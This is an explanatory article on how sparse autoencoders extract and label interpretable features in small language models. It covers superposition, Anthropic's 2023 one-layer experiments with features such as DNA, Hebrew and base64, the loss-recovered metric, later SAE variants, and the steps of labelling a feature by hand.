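# How interpretable features in small language models are found, labelled and checked

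## What is a feature, and how is it extracted from a language model?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. To make a prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers whose meanings are not specified in training. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent. Since 2023, much of this research has studied *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal values, found by a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its value is zero on most pieces of text, and someone who reads the pieces on which it is active can often give it a short label, such as "DNA sequences" or "Hebrew".

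Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known early demonstration in October 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. According to Anthropic's short summary of the work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, they found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Hebrew text.

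### Tokens, neurons and next-token scores

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or part of a character. A common English word is usually one token, a DNA sequence splits into pieces such as AGT or GCC, and the Arabic letter ث takes two tokens, one for each byte of its encoding.

The 2023 model is a one-layer transformer, the simplest complete version of the design behind today's language models. For each token, it keeps a list of 128 numbers called the residual stream. Each component takes this list as input and adds its output to it. The attention block comes first and brings in information from earlier tokens. The next block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), multiplies the 128 numbers by a table of weights to get 512 new ones and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The resulting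 512 values are the neurons. The MLP then uses a second table of weights to turn them back into 128 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream.

A final table converts the sum into one score, or logit, for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model's loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

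A neuron is one of 512 slots, and its value is recomputed at every token. Trying to interpret this model one neuron at a time, by noting what kind of text makes each value high, mostly fails. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated kinds of text. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. You can't tell from a high value which of the four is present, and setting the neuron to zero would disturb the model's handling of all of them.

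### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Text contains far more distinguishable things than a layer has neurons, but nearly all of them are absent at any given token. A network can therefore give each one its own direction, which is a combination of neuron activations in fixed proportions. It can fit in more directions than it has neurons if the angles between them are slightly less than right angles. This causes interference, so when one feature is active, others with nearby directions look slightly active too.

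A network can store two features in one neuron with few errors if both features are rarely active. In a hypothetical example, a neuron can take negative values, and feature P raises its value while feature Q lowers it. If P is active at 0.7 and Q is inactive, the value is 0.7. Reading P as ReLU(value) gives 0.7 and reading Q as ReLU(−value) gives 0, and both are correct. If P and Q are both active at 0.7, the value is 0, so both readings are 0 and both are wrong. But if each feature is active independently on one token in a thousand, both are active together on only about one token in a million.

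Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements in training. Each of their made-up input features was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features that were nearly always present and two dimensions, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more of them than it had dimensions. In runs with 20 features and five dimensions, opposite pairs like P and Q appeared first, followed by more complicated shapes. A version of the network without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, because it could not cut off small amounts of interference.

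This shows that superposition happens in at least some networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of it carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, lists three ways they can arise without it. In one, the features are at exact right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons.

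Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there and divides its probability among three tokens everywhere else, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two contexts, even though a single neuron firing for mutually exclusive contexts involves no superposition. Models that the team trained to have very few neurons active at a time still had polysemantic neurons. So they stopped trying to build a model with readable neurons and instead looked for more interpretable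 units inside an ordinary trained model.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes the neuron values at one token and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a learned stock. The stock is the dictionary, and it usually holds many more directions than the layer has neurons. In symbols:

```
f    = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)
x̂    = W_d f + b_d
loss = average over tokens of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₁ )
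```

The first line is the encoder. Here x is the list of neuron values at one token, 512 numbers in the 2023 model. The SAE subtracts b_d, a learned list of 512 offsets that starts out at a typical set of neuron values, so the features only have to represent differences from it. W_e is a table of weights with one row per feature. Multiplying a row by x − b_d gives a single number that measures how strongly the input matches that feature. The SAE then adds b_e, a second learned list with one offset per feature. A negative offset keeps the feature at zero until the match is strong enough, because ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The output, f, lists the activation of every feature at this token, and most of its entries should be zero.

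In the second line, the decoder rebuilds the neuron values. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activation, sums the results and adds b_d back. The hat on x̂ marks it as a reconstruction.

The third line is the quantity that training minimizes. The first part, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the true values and the rebuilt ones. The second part, ‖f‖₁, is the L1 penalty, which is just the sum of the activations, since they are never negative. The researcher picks λ, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the squared error. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the 512 values but leave the penalty as a sum, which only changes the scale of λ. They also hold every direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing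 the reconstruction, by halving all the activations and doubling all the directions.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1: DNA at (1, 0), Hebrew at (0, 1) and HTTP at (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero. The first neuron responds to both DNA and HTTP, the second to both Hebrew and HTTP, so both are polysemantic. At some token the neurons have the values (1.2, 1.6). Two sums rebuild these values exactly:

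| Decomposition | Squared error | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × HTTP | 0 | 2 |
| 1.2 × DNA + 1.6 × Hebrew | 0 | 2.8 |

The two explanations give the same squared error, but the single feature has a lower penalty, so training moves the SAE towards it. This assumes that unrelated things rarely occur together. If a token really did combine DNA at 1.2 with Hebrew at 1.6, it would give the same two neuron values, and the SAE would wrongly represent it as HTTP. Such exact coincidences should be much less common with 512 neurons than with two.

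As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks all activations. In the same example, with λ = 0.2, an HTTP activation of 2 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 0.4, so the loss is 0.4. An activation of 1.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.38, so the loss is 0.39. Minimizing the loss therefore gives an activation slightly below the correct value of 2.

It also shows why the encoder needs its own weights. If the encoder row for DNA were the same as the DNA direction, (1, 0), it would wrongly output 1.2 on the HTTP token. A row of (1, −0.75) outputs 1 on pure DNA and 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 on the HTTP token. Bricken and colleagues found that, in training, features with similar directions had encoder rows that were further apart, which kept the features from activating each other. However, in the two-neuron case the HTTP direction lies between the other two, and no single row followed by a ReLU can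 give the correct HTTP value at every strength while staying at zero for pure DNA and pure Hebrew.

Stronger procedures search for the best combination of directions separately for each input. Bricken and colleagues tried several but preferred the plain encoder because it can handle billions of examples, and because they worried that a stronger search might recover features the language model itself cannot use. An SAE has much the same form as the MLP it reads from, so it should be roughly as good as the model, but no better, at extracting features from superposition.

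It is unclear whether a feature is something in the model or only a useful way of describing it. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to give a satisfactory definition and worked with several at once, while Bricken and colleagues were agnostic. Some later papers call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the model really represents. Below, "feature" means the learned direction, whether or not it matches something the model really represents.

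### The 2023 model and its runs

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They deliberately used a lot of text for such a small network because they guessed that long training would give cleaner features. A small model also probably has fewer features to find, and with only one layer, its output scores are close to a weighted sum of the feature activations, so a feature's effect on the next token is easy to calculate. They conceded that a model with such a simple path from neurons to output may fit the idea that features are directions unusually well, and that deeper models might fit it less well.

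To make the SAE's training data, the team ran the model over 40 million passages and recorded the values of its 512 neurons at 250 tokens in each, which gave 10 billion lists of values. The SAE trained on a little over 8 billion of these lists, in shuffled batches of 8,192 and without repeats. The team trained dictionaries of many sizes this way, from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). They also trained a second language model that differed from the first only in its random starting weights, and trained separate dictionaries for it.

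The DNA feature is named A/1/2937. The letter stands for the language model (A is the main one, B the second), the middle number for the SAE training run, and the last number for the feature's place in that run's dictionary. The same last number in another run refers to an unrelated feature. Neurons are named similarly, as in A/neurons/67. Dictionary size increases from run A/0 to run A/5, with 512 features in A/0, 4,096 in A/1, 16,384 in A/2 and 131,072 in A/5. Larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones.

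Most of the paper's analysis concerns A/1, which has 4,096 features. During training, a feature can become dead, meaning that no input activates it. The loss then no longer depends on the feature's weights, so training alone cannot revive it. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million, the team therefore looked for features that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed each one toward an input that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. The finished dictionary still had 168 dead features, which did not activate on any of 100 million test tokens.

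A further 292 features were active on fewer than one token in a million. A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and Bricken and colleagues call these 292 the ultralow-density cluster. They could interpret almost none of them and suspected that the cluster was an artefact of SAE training, with no counterpart in the language model. They left both groups out of their later measurements, leaving 3,636 features. Anthropic's "more than 4,000" seems to be the size of the dictionary, so the number of working features in that run is about a tenth lower.

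Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then outside the team, also ran into the problem when he trained an SAE on a different one-layer model. He described the result in a comment that Bricken and colleagues printed with their paper. Many of his features were interpretable, which supports the main finding. He had no dead features, but more than half of the dictionary fell into a cluster of features that were each active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of them had the same encoder weights, and he could not work out what they responded to. He also checked how closely features line up with neurons, and found that about 4% of the feature directions could each be accounted for by one neuron, another 4% needed two to ten, and the remaining 92% were spread widely over the layer.

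### How much of the layer the features account for

A dictionary could contain many readable features and still miss most of what the layer does. To measure this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron values with the SAE's reconstruction, let the language model finish its computation and measured how much worse its predictions became. They compared this with the effect of setting the whole MLP to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 3.00 for the intact model, 4.00 without the MLP and 3.21 with the reconstruction. Removing the MLP raises the loss by 1.00 and using the reconstruction raises it by 0.21, so the share of loss recovered is 79%. They report a share of 79% for A/1 and 94.5% for A/5, which has 32 times as many features.

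These percentages overstate how well the method works, mainly because they set 0% at the model's loss with the MLP removed. The rest of the model learned its weights with the MLP in place, so removing it leaves a worse model than one that never had an MLP. That raises the baseline loss and makes any reconstruction score higher. If a fair baseline in the invented example were 3.50 instead of 4.00, the same reconstruction would score 58%. Bricken and colleagues say they consider the figure an overestimate. They mention informal experiments, whose data they did not publish, in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages. This suggests that a model can recover a high share of the loss without capturing the original layer in detail.

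The 79% figure calls for caution for two more reasons. Common features probably account for most of the easy gains, so the last few per cent may require a very large number of rare ones. The measure also counts every feature that helps the reconstruction, including those that nobody can interpret and those whose weak activations mix several topics. Still, switching off individual features in A/1 changed predictions in the expected ways, so the figure does seem to reflect something real.

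Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) later reported the damage more simply, as the increase in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original internal values, without dividing by the effect of deleting a component. It also reported the share of variation in those values that the SAE fails to reproduce. The researchers add that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE.

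### SAEs since 2023

Most changes to the design have targeted the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations at each token, with K fixed in advance. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active features but ignores how strongly they are active, so in the two-neuron example, reporting 1.9 instead of 2 would not lower the penalty. Gemma Scope 2, an open collection from Google DeepMind, uses JumpReLU throughout. It has SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its largest dictionaries hold about a million features. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also mentions that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Other groups have continued to work on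 SAEs, and by 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, listed SAEs for newer open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

Better reconstruction does not establish that an SAE has found the right features. Artificial data allows a direct check because the true features are known, and the results can depend heavily on the SAE's settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a test with 128 true features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K at 20 and 23.4% with K at 50. The same check cannot be run on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

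The case against neurons has also weakened somewhat. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many internal units Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, needs to choose a verb that agrees with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They ranked the units by influence, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost perfectly, so neurons did about as well as SAE features. Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because those used the output of the MLP block, after the second table of weights has mixed the neurons together. The same test needs about 100 times as many units there. The result means that an SAE is not the only way to get a compact account of what a model is doing. But the neuron for citations, dialogue,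 HTTP and Korean is still just as hard to label, because a small set of neurons can carry one behaviour while each of them also contributes to others.

No variant of SAE training supplies labels for the features. The loss depends only on how close the reconstruction is and how large or numerous the activations are. For A/1/2937, the trained SAE contains 512 encoder weights, an offset and a direction made of 512 more numbers. People added the word "DNA" after looking at the text on which the feature was active.

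## What kinds of features have been found in small language models?

Most features that researchers have described in small models respond to something a reader can see in the text, such as a script, a file format, a word or a stock phrase. Bricken and colleagues thought their features too varied for a short summary and did not tally the features in their dictionaries, but they described several recurring types. The table sorts examples into seven kinds. The single-token example comes from *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the rest come from Bricken and colleagues' runs.

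| Kind | Example | Active on | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole context | A/1/2937 | DNA sequences | AGT, GCC and similar groups |
| Script or language | A/1/416 | Hebrew text | Hebrew letters, or the bytes that begin them |
| Token in a context | A/0/341 | "the" in mathematics | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Single token | no. 2663 | "God" | bless, forbid, damn, -zilla |
| Fragment of a character | A/1/1016 | the first byte of a Hebrew letter | the byte that completes it |
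| Fixed sequence | A/2/12310 | "COVID-" | 19 |
| Formatting | A/0/207 | words in capitals, as in ARRAY_MAX_VALUE | an underscore |

A feature can fit more than one of these kinds. For example, feature A/0/20 responds to the token `<` in HTML, the code that web pages are written in, so it could be classed as a formatting feature or as a token-in-context feature.

The last column can also be used to correct the third. A/0/341 is most active on "the" in mathematical text, but the label "the in mathematics" seems too narrow. The feature is also active on words such as "special" and "this", and it raises the scores of adjectives such as "latter" as well as nouns. This would fit a feature that marks places where a mathematical noun phrase is in progress. Every feature in a one-layer model can be described by its effect on the output scores as well as by what activates it, because the MLP is the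 last step before those scores.

### Contexts, scripts and languages

A context feature is active throughout text of one kind, whatever the individual tokens are. Besides DNA, the best-studied example is base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. In the smallest dictionary, one feature seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. It makes the model more likely to predict further base64 tokens, which look like random letters (zf, mF, Gp). Larger dictionaries split this feature into several.

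Bricken and colleagues suggest that the MLP layer holds so many context features because an MLP neuron can add up evidence from many tokens, while an attention head mostly relates one earlier token and the current token to an output. Recognizing a context takes that evidence, since CAT could be part of a DNA sequence or the word "cat" in capitals.

Features for scripts are easy to confuse with features for languages. Feature A/1/3450 is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script, so the label "Arabic" fits only if it means the script. There are also features for French (A/0/14) and German (A/0/493). These languages share most of their letters with English, so the alphabet alone is not enough to identify them.

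Some context features are closer to topics. Run A/3 has features for Australia, Canada, Africa and Israel–Palestine, which predict place names from those regions when the grammar calls for one. Features for people are much narrower. One, for example, responds to a particular name and predicts the words likely to follow. Earlier researchers had found neurons for emotions in a model trained on images and text, but Bricken and colleagues found no clear equivalent. Their model may be too small to have one, or they may have missed it, since browsing thousands of features is an unreliable way to show that something is missing.

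### Tokens with and without a context

Features for a token in a particular context were far more common than the team expected. Run A/4 has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". A/0/341 covers "the" in mathematical prose generally, and larger dictionaries have more specialized versions, each with its own predictions:

- In machine learning (A/2/15021), "the" leads to "dataset" and "classifier".
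- In abstract algebra and topology (A/2/4878), it leads to "quotient" and "subgroup".
- In writing about gravitation and field theory (A/2/2609), it leads to "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

One possible reason for combined features, such as one for "the" in physics, is that they allow sharper predictions than separate features for "the" and for physics, although separate features would seem more economical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model should raise the score of "Lagrangian" by 6 after "the" in physics, but leave it unchanged after "the" elsewhere or after other words in physics. The effects of separate features add up, so if each contributes 0 by itself, the two together also contribute 0. A combined feature can add the 6 because it is active only on "the" in physics.

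The SAE may instead create the combined features. If "the" and physics have directions at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is 2. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs the same neuron values with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), which lowers the penalty. Training therefore favours the combination even if the language model represents the two separately. Bricken and colleagues believed the first explanation was partly true, but they did not settle the question.

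Later SAEs have the same pattern. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists at least 15 features for the word "the" in one layer of a public Matryoshka SAE, a design that trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. The design of an SAE also affects which kinds of features it finds, so a list of a model's features partly reflects the SAE used. In the same paper, when the small model Pythia-160M read exam questions, the features of Matryoshka SAEs mainly reflected grammatical information such as parts of speech. One group of features in the paper's own design, which uses the fact that neighbouring tokens tend to share a topic, reflected the question's topic instead.

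Features that respond to a single token in any context are common in the smallest dictionaries. They are puzzling because a language model can learn which token usually follows "God" without using the MLP. The residual stream carries the current token straight to the output. Bricken and colleagues think these features are merged versions of narrower ones. For example, a small dictionary has one feature for " P" at the start of a word such as "Pattern", while a larger one has many, each for " P" in a different context. A feature for "God" looks like such a merger because it predicts both "bless" and the end of "Godzilla". *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* guesses that a larger dictionary would separate the two.

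Single-token features are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found something the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of a trained model's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many features of the shuffled model responded to one token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The others were active on arbitrary-looking parts of broad contexts such as code, and the team could make little sense of them. Features for mathematics or DNA are therefore better evidence of learning than features for individual words.

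### Fragments of characters and memorized phrases

Some features respond to tokens that encode only part of a character. Most Tamil characters take two tokens. The letter ண, for example, is `\xe0\xae` followed by `\xa3`. Roughly, the first token identifies the script and the second identifies the letter. One feature is active on the first token and predicts a second token, and another is active on the second token and predicts the start of a new character.

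Chinese is slightly more complicated because common characters have their own token and many others are split. A whole character and the second part of a split one can both be followed by another whole character or the first part of a split one, so one feature is active on both. A second feature is active only on first parts.

Some features respond to fixed sequences longer than a word. The feature that predicts the 19 in COVID-19 needs only a few tokens of context, and attention could in principle make the same prediction without the MLP. In A/4, Bricken and colleagues found a series of features that together seem to memorize part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The phrase is standard wording in the licences at the top of open-source software files, so it must have appeared many times in the training data. Each feature is active at one point in the phrase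 and is nearly binary. The team found such features only in large dictionaries, and were somewhat surprised to find any so narrow in a layer of 512 neurons.

### Chains of features

In both the licence phrase and the Tamil characters, one feature makes a token more likely, and that token activates the next feature. Bricken and colleagues compare such chains to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

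The shortest chain is a single feature that keeps itself going. A base64 feature raises the scores of tokens such as Qg and zA, and if one of these comes next, the same feature is active again. Programmers' names for constants, such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, need two features:

1. At ARRAY, the capitals feature (A/0/207) is active and makes an underscore more likely.
2. At the underscore, a second feature (A/0/358) is active and makes another word in capitals more likely.
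3. At MAX, the capitals feature is active again, and the cycle repeats.

Four features form a simple chain for HTML. The first responds to the opening bracket of a tag and predicts a tag name such as `div`. The second predicts a closing bracket after the name, the third predicts a line break and indentation after the closing bracket, and the fourth predicts a new opening bracket after the indentation. This chain alone would produce something like `<div>`, a new line with two tabs, and `<span>`. In logs of IRC, an old chat system, `<` instead comes before a user's nickname, and a different set of features predicts the nickname, the closing bracket and a short remark, often about Linux.

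The features in such a chain have no direct connection inside the network. Because the model has only one MLP layer, a feature can influence the next one only through the token between them, which is either generated by the model or part of the input text. Training also never rewarded the features for working together. Each became useful for predicting ordinary documents, and they form a chain because those documents contain the pattern.

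The diagrams are also neat partly because they come from A/0, the smallest dictionary. Even so, the HTML diagram leaves out what happens after a token like `href`, which starts a link address inside a tag. In larger dictionaries, each step splits into several features, which makes the chain much harder to draw.

### Legal language and HTTP requests

Anthropic's four best-known examples are features for DNA, Hebrew, legal language and HTTP requests. They come from a short announcement that Bricken and colleagues published on 5 October 2023, a day after their paper. The announcement also lists a feature for nutrition statements. Of these five, the paper reports quantitative tests only for the DNA and Hebrew features.

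Legal language appears in the body of the paper as the memorized licence phrase. This is much narrower than the label suggests, since features that complete one sentence of a software licence may not respond to a contract or a court judgment. HTTP requests appear as one of the four kinds of text that a polysemantic neuron responds to, which does not show that a separate feature for them exists. Anthropic published activating examples for all its features online, so the labels for legal language and HTTP requests can rest on someone having read those examples, but this is weaker evidence than a test. For a test, it would be fairly easy to write a rule that recognizes HTTP requests, which begin with a line in a fixed format, but much harder to write one for legal language, which has no special alphabet or format.

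Similar features in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model OpenAI released in 2019, give some idea of what such labels can mean. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the standard SAEs for this model are a set by Joseph Bloom, with 24,576 features at each of 12 points in the residual stream. A language model has labelled every feature, and Neuronpedia displays them. One feature from the middle of the network has two automatic labels: "references to HTTP and HTTPS protocols", and a longer one that mentions caching, headers, requests and responses. It is active on 0.028% of tokens. The tokens it promotes most include "://", "HTTP", "headers" and "POST", which fit both labels, but also "UDP", a network protocol that is not part of HTTP. The feature may therefore be about network protocols more generally. Both labels describe references to HTTP, which could equally be articles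 about web servers or the raw requests in Anthropic's list.

Other labels in the same collection are less certain. On Neuronpedia, one feature has the labels "mentions of the word 'legal'" and "instances of the word 'leg'". A feature that responds to the letters l-e-g could receive either label without being a feature for legal language. Another feature has labels from two models that both mention headers, but one is about header files in programming and the other is about HTTP headers.

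Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues trained a one-layer model and SAEs for *Reading The Dictionary*, and automated labelling identified a feature for Japanese legal terminology. This is the closest match to legal language as a context, but its label also lacks a quantitative test. The team guessed that more than half of their features with readable activating text did not promote tokens that matched that text, but they could not rule out a mistake in their calculations.

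### The same kinds in other small models

Several of the 2023 features resemble single neurons in other models. Bricken and colleagues point to one-layer models Anthropic had trained earlier with SoLU, an activation function designed to make each neuron respond to one thing. Those models had neurons for base64, for hexadecimal numbers (which use the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F) and for text in capitals, and the smallest SAE dictionary has a feature for each. Bricken and colleagues also found features for French and for prime factors, like ones Gurnee and colleagues had reported in 2023. The team judged these resemblances without measuring how closely the activations agree. But the earlier results did not depend on SAEs, which makes it less likely that the features are a product of the method.

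*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. Its method uses the model's weights and one sample text to predict what a neuron will respond to, and it found neurons that were inactive throughout that sample.

In 2023, Logan Smith examined a layer of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers, in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. One feature responds to the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting system for mathematics, but not to the one that closes it. Its activation reached about 5 on formulas and was only 0.14 on a dollar sign in a sentence about a $100 billion tariff. This feature represents a token in a context, like "the" in mathematics. But SAEs do not always merge a token with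 its context. In "Let u be f(8). Let w", the final token activates one feature for the letter w and another for a letter that follows "Let". The "600+" in the title is an estimate based on directions that two separately trained dictionaries had in common, and Smith checked about 70 by hand. Cunningham and colleagues later extended this work on Pythia models, with results similar to Anthropic's, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

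The kinds of features also vary with depth in models with many layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counted 364 single-token features in GPT-2 small, 331 of them in the first layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, no layer had more than 6% of the single-token features with one family of SAEs, while another family had more of them in later layers. The comparison between models is loose because the paper identified the features by their activations in GPT-2 and by their directions in Gemma. The paper also defines "single-token" loosely, as a feature listed under "Parks" is also active on "parking" and "Recreation". *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) looks at features that are active unusually often and describes a shift from the structure of the text in early layers to meaning in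 the middle layers and the coming output in the final layers.

Some features respond to the form of a word. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an example from Anthropic's one-layer model, in which the two most active features on the word "growing" both respond to the "-ing" form of "grow". Other work has looked for more abstract features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) selected 100 features from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to indicate reasoning, then added tokens associated with each feature to other text to test whether the tokens activated it. On one of two datasets, 44 of the features depended on the wider context and only two were strongly driven by the tokens. But a closer look at 40 context-dependent features found no genuine reasoning feature. They mostly responded to surface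 properties of the text, such as formal sentence structure, specialist vocabulary or phrases that mark the steps of a procedure.

### What the training text contributes

An SAE can find a feature for DNA only if the language model was trained on enough DNA sequences for representing them to improve its predictions. The Pile contains a lot of code and scientific writing, and many of the 2023 features reflect this. The clearest example is A/1/3949, which responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citation codes such as @pone.0082392, and predicts the full stop that follows. The feature is active on one token in 5,000, and the larger of its two clusters of activations contains only such citations. From this, Bricken and colleagues worked out that abbreviations for PLOS journals make up at least one in 10,000 tokens of the Pile. The features for IRC chats about Linux and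 for software licences probably have a similar origin. The team expected many features to appear in other models and others to be specific to this dataset.

Ayonrinde and colleagues used a different mix of documents, with about 70% from C4, a collection of web pages, and most of the rest from Wikipedia in English, French, Arabic, Japanese and Yoruba. Besides the Japanese legal feature, they found one for Arabic words inside English text. They note that Japanese and Arabic take more tokens per letter than English, so these languages make up a larger share of the SAE's training data than of the documents. The tokenizer can therefore affect which languages get features, even when the documents stay the same.

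The examples people find for a feature also depend on the text they search. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), Neuronpedia's passages come from OpenWebText for GPT-2 small and from the Pile for Gemma-2-2B. If a feature responds to something rare in that collection, readers may see few or no examples of it.

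## How does a researcher get from activating text to a label?

To label a feature by hand, a researcher reads text that activates it, guesses what the examples have in common, and then looks for text that would disprove the guess. Language models now write most labels, because large dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand. These models work from the same kind of evidence, so they can make many of the same mistakes as people.

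### The procedure on one feature

A researcher first collects examples of text that activate the feature. For their online display, Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens of training text and took only ten tokens from each passage, so no single document could supply all of a feature's examples. The display shows each of these tokens with four tokens on either side.

The researcher notes which token the feature is active on and what comes before it. The model only uses text up to the current token, so later tokens can't have caused the activation, but they show what the feature may be helping to predict. Feature A/1/2357, for example, is active on pieces of long, random-looking strings of letters and digits, which suggests the label "base64".

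Researchers tend to form their first hypothesis from strong examples, which are usually the easiest to read, and then test it on weaker ones. If ordinary program code or web addresses appeared at a tenth of the maximum activation, "base64" would describe only part of what the feature responds to. For A/1/2357, random examples from each level of activation mostly fit the label, although the feature's measured agreement with a simple rule for base64 is only moderate.

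All of this evidence comes from text that activates the feature, so the researcher also needs to look for text that fits the label but doesn't activate it. Inside base64 strings, A/1/2357 is often zero on single digits such as 2, 4, 7 and 9, so the label "base64" is too broad and "letters in base64" fits better. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) quantifies this step by generating new text that resembles the activating examples and checking whether the feature responds.

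Finally, the researcher compares the label with the tokens the feature promotes. A/1/2357 passes this check because it promotes more base64 tokens. A mismatch can mean the label is too narrow, as it was for "the in mathematics".

### Three features for base64

The smallest dictionary has a single base64 feature, A/0/45. In run A/1, three features replace it, and together they seem to cover the same tokens. All three predict plausible base64 tokens, so someone who read a few strong examples of each could easily give them the same label.

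A/1/2357 activates more on letters, and A/1/2364 activates more on digits. The two features promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. Base64 allows two digits in a row, but Bricken and colleagues think the difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so Bq89mp becomes Bq, 89 and mp, never Bq, 8, 9 and mp. A single-digit token is therefore never followed by another digit, even in a random string. A separate feature for digits lets the model use this fact.

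The third feature, A/1/1544, had no obvious rule. It was active on some base64 strings and not on others, and to a reader they all look equally random. The clue was the token ICAgICAg, to which it responds particularly strongly. Each base64 character stands for six bits, so four characters encode three bytes. In ASCII, the basic code for English letters, digits and punctuation, a space is the byte 00100000. Three spaces in a row make 24 bits, which base64 regroups like this:

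```
three spaces:   00100000  00100000  00100000
regrouped:      001000  000010  000000  100000
as numbers:     8       2       0       32
in base64:      I       C       A       g
```

So ICAgICAg decodes to six spaces, which suggested that A/1/1544 responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The team checked this by decoding the strongest examples of all three features. Base64 only decodes correctly from the start of a group of four characters, and an example may begin in the middle of one, so for each example they chose the substring that gave the most printable characters. Only the examples for A/1/1544 contained substrings that decode to ASCII text.

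Choosing the best substring makes it easier to find readable text by accident, but the same would have happened with the other two features, so the comparison is fair. The comparison covers only the strongest examples, so the label is less certain at weaker activations.

A model could plausibly pick up this distinction without decoding anything. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0 bit, so the first of every four base64 characters always comes from the first half of the base64 alphabet, A to Z and a to f. Compressed images and other binary data have no such restriction.

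### How narrow a label should be

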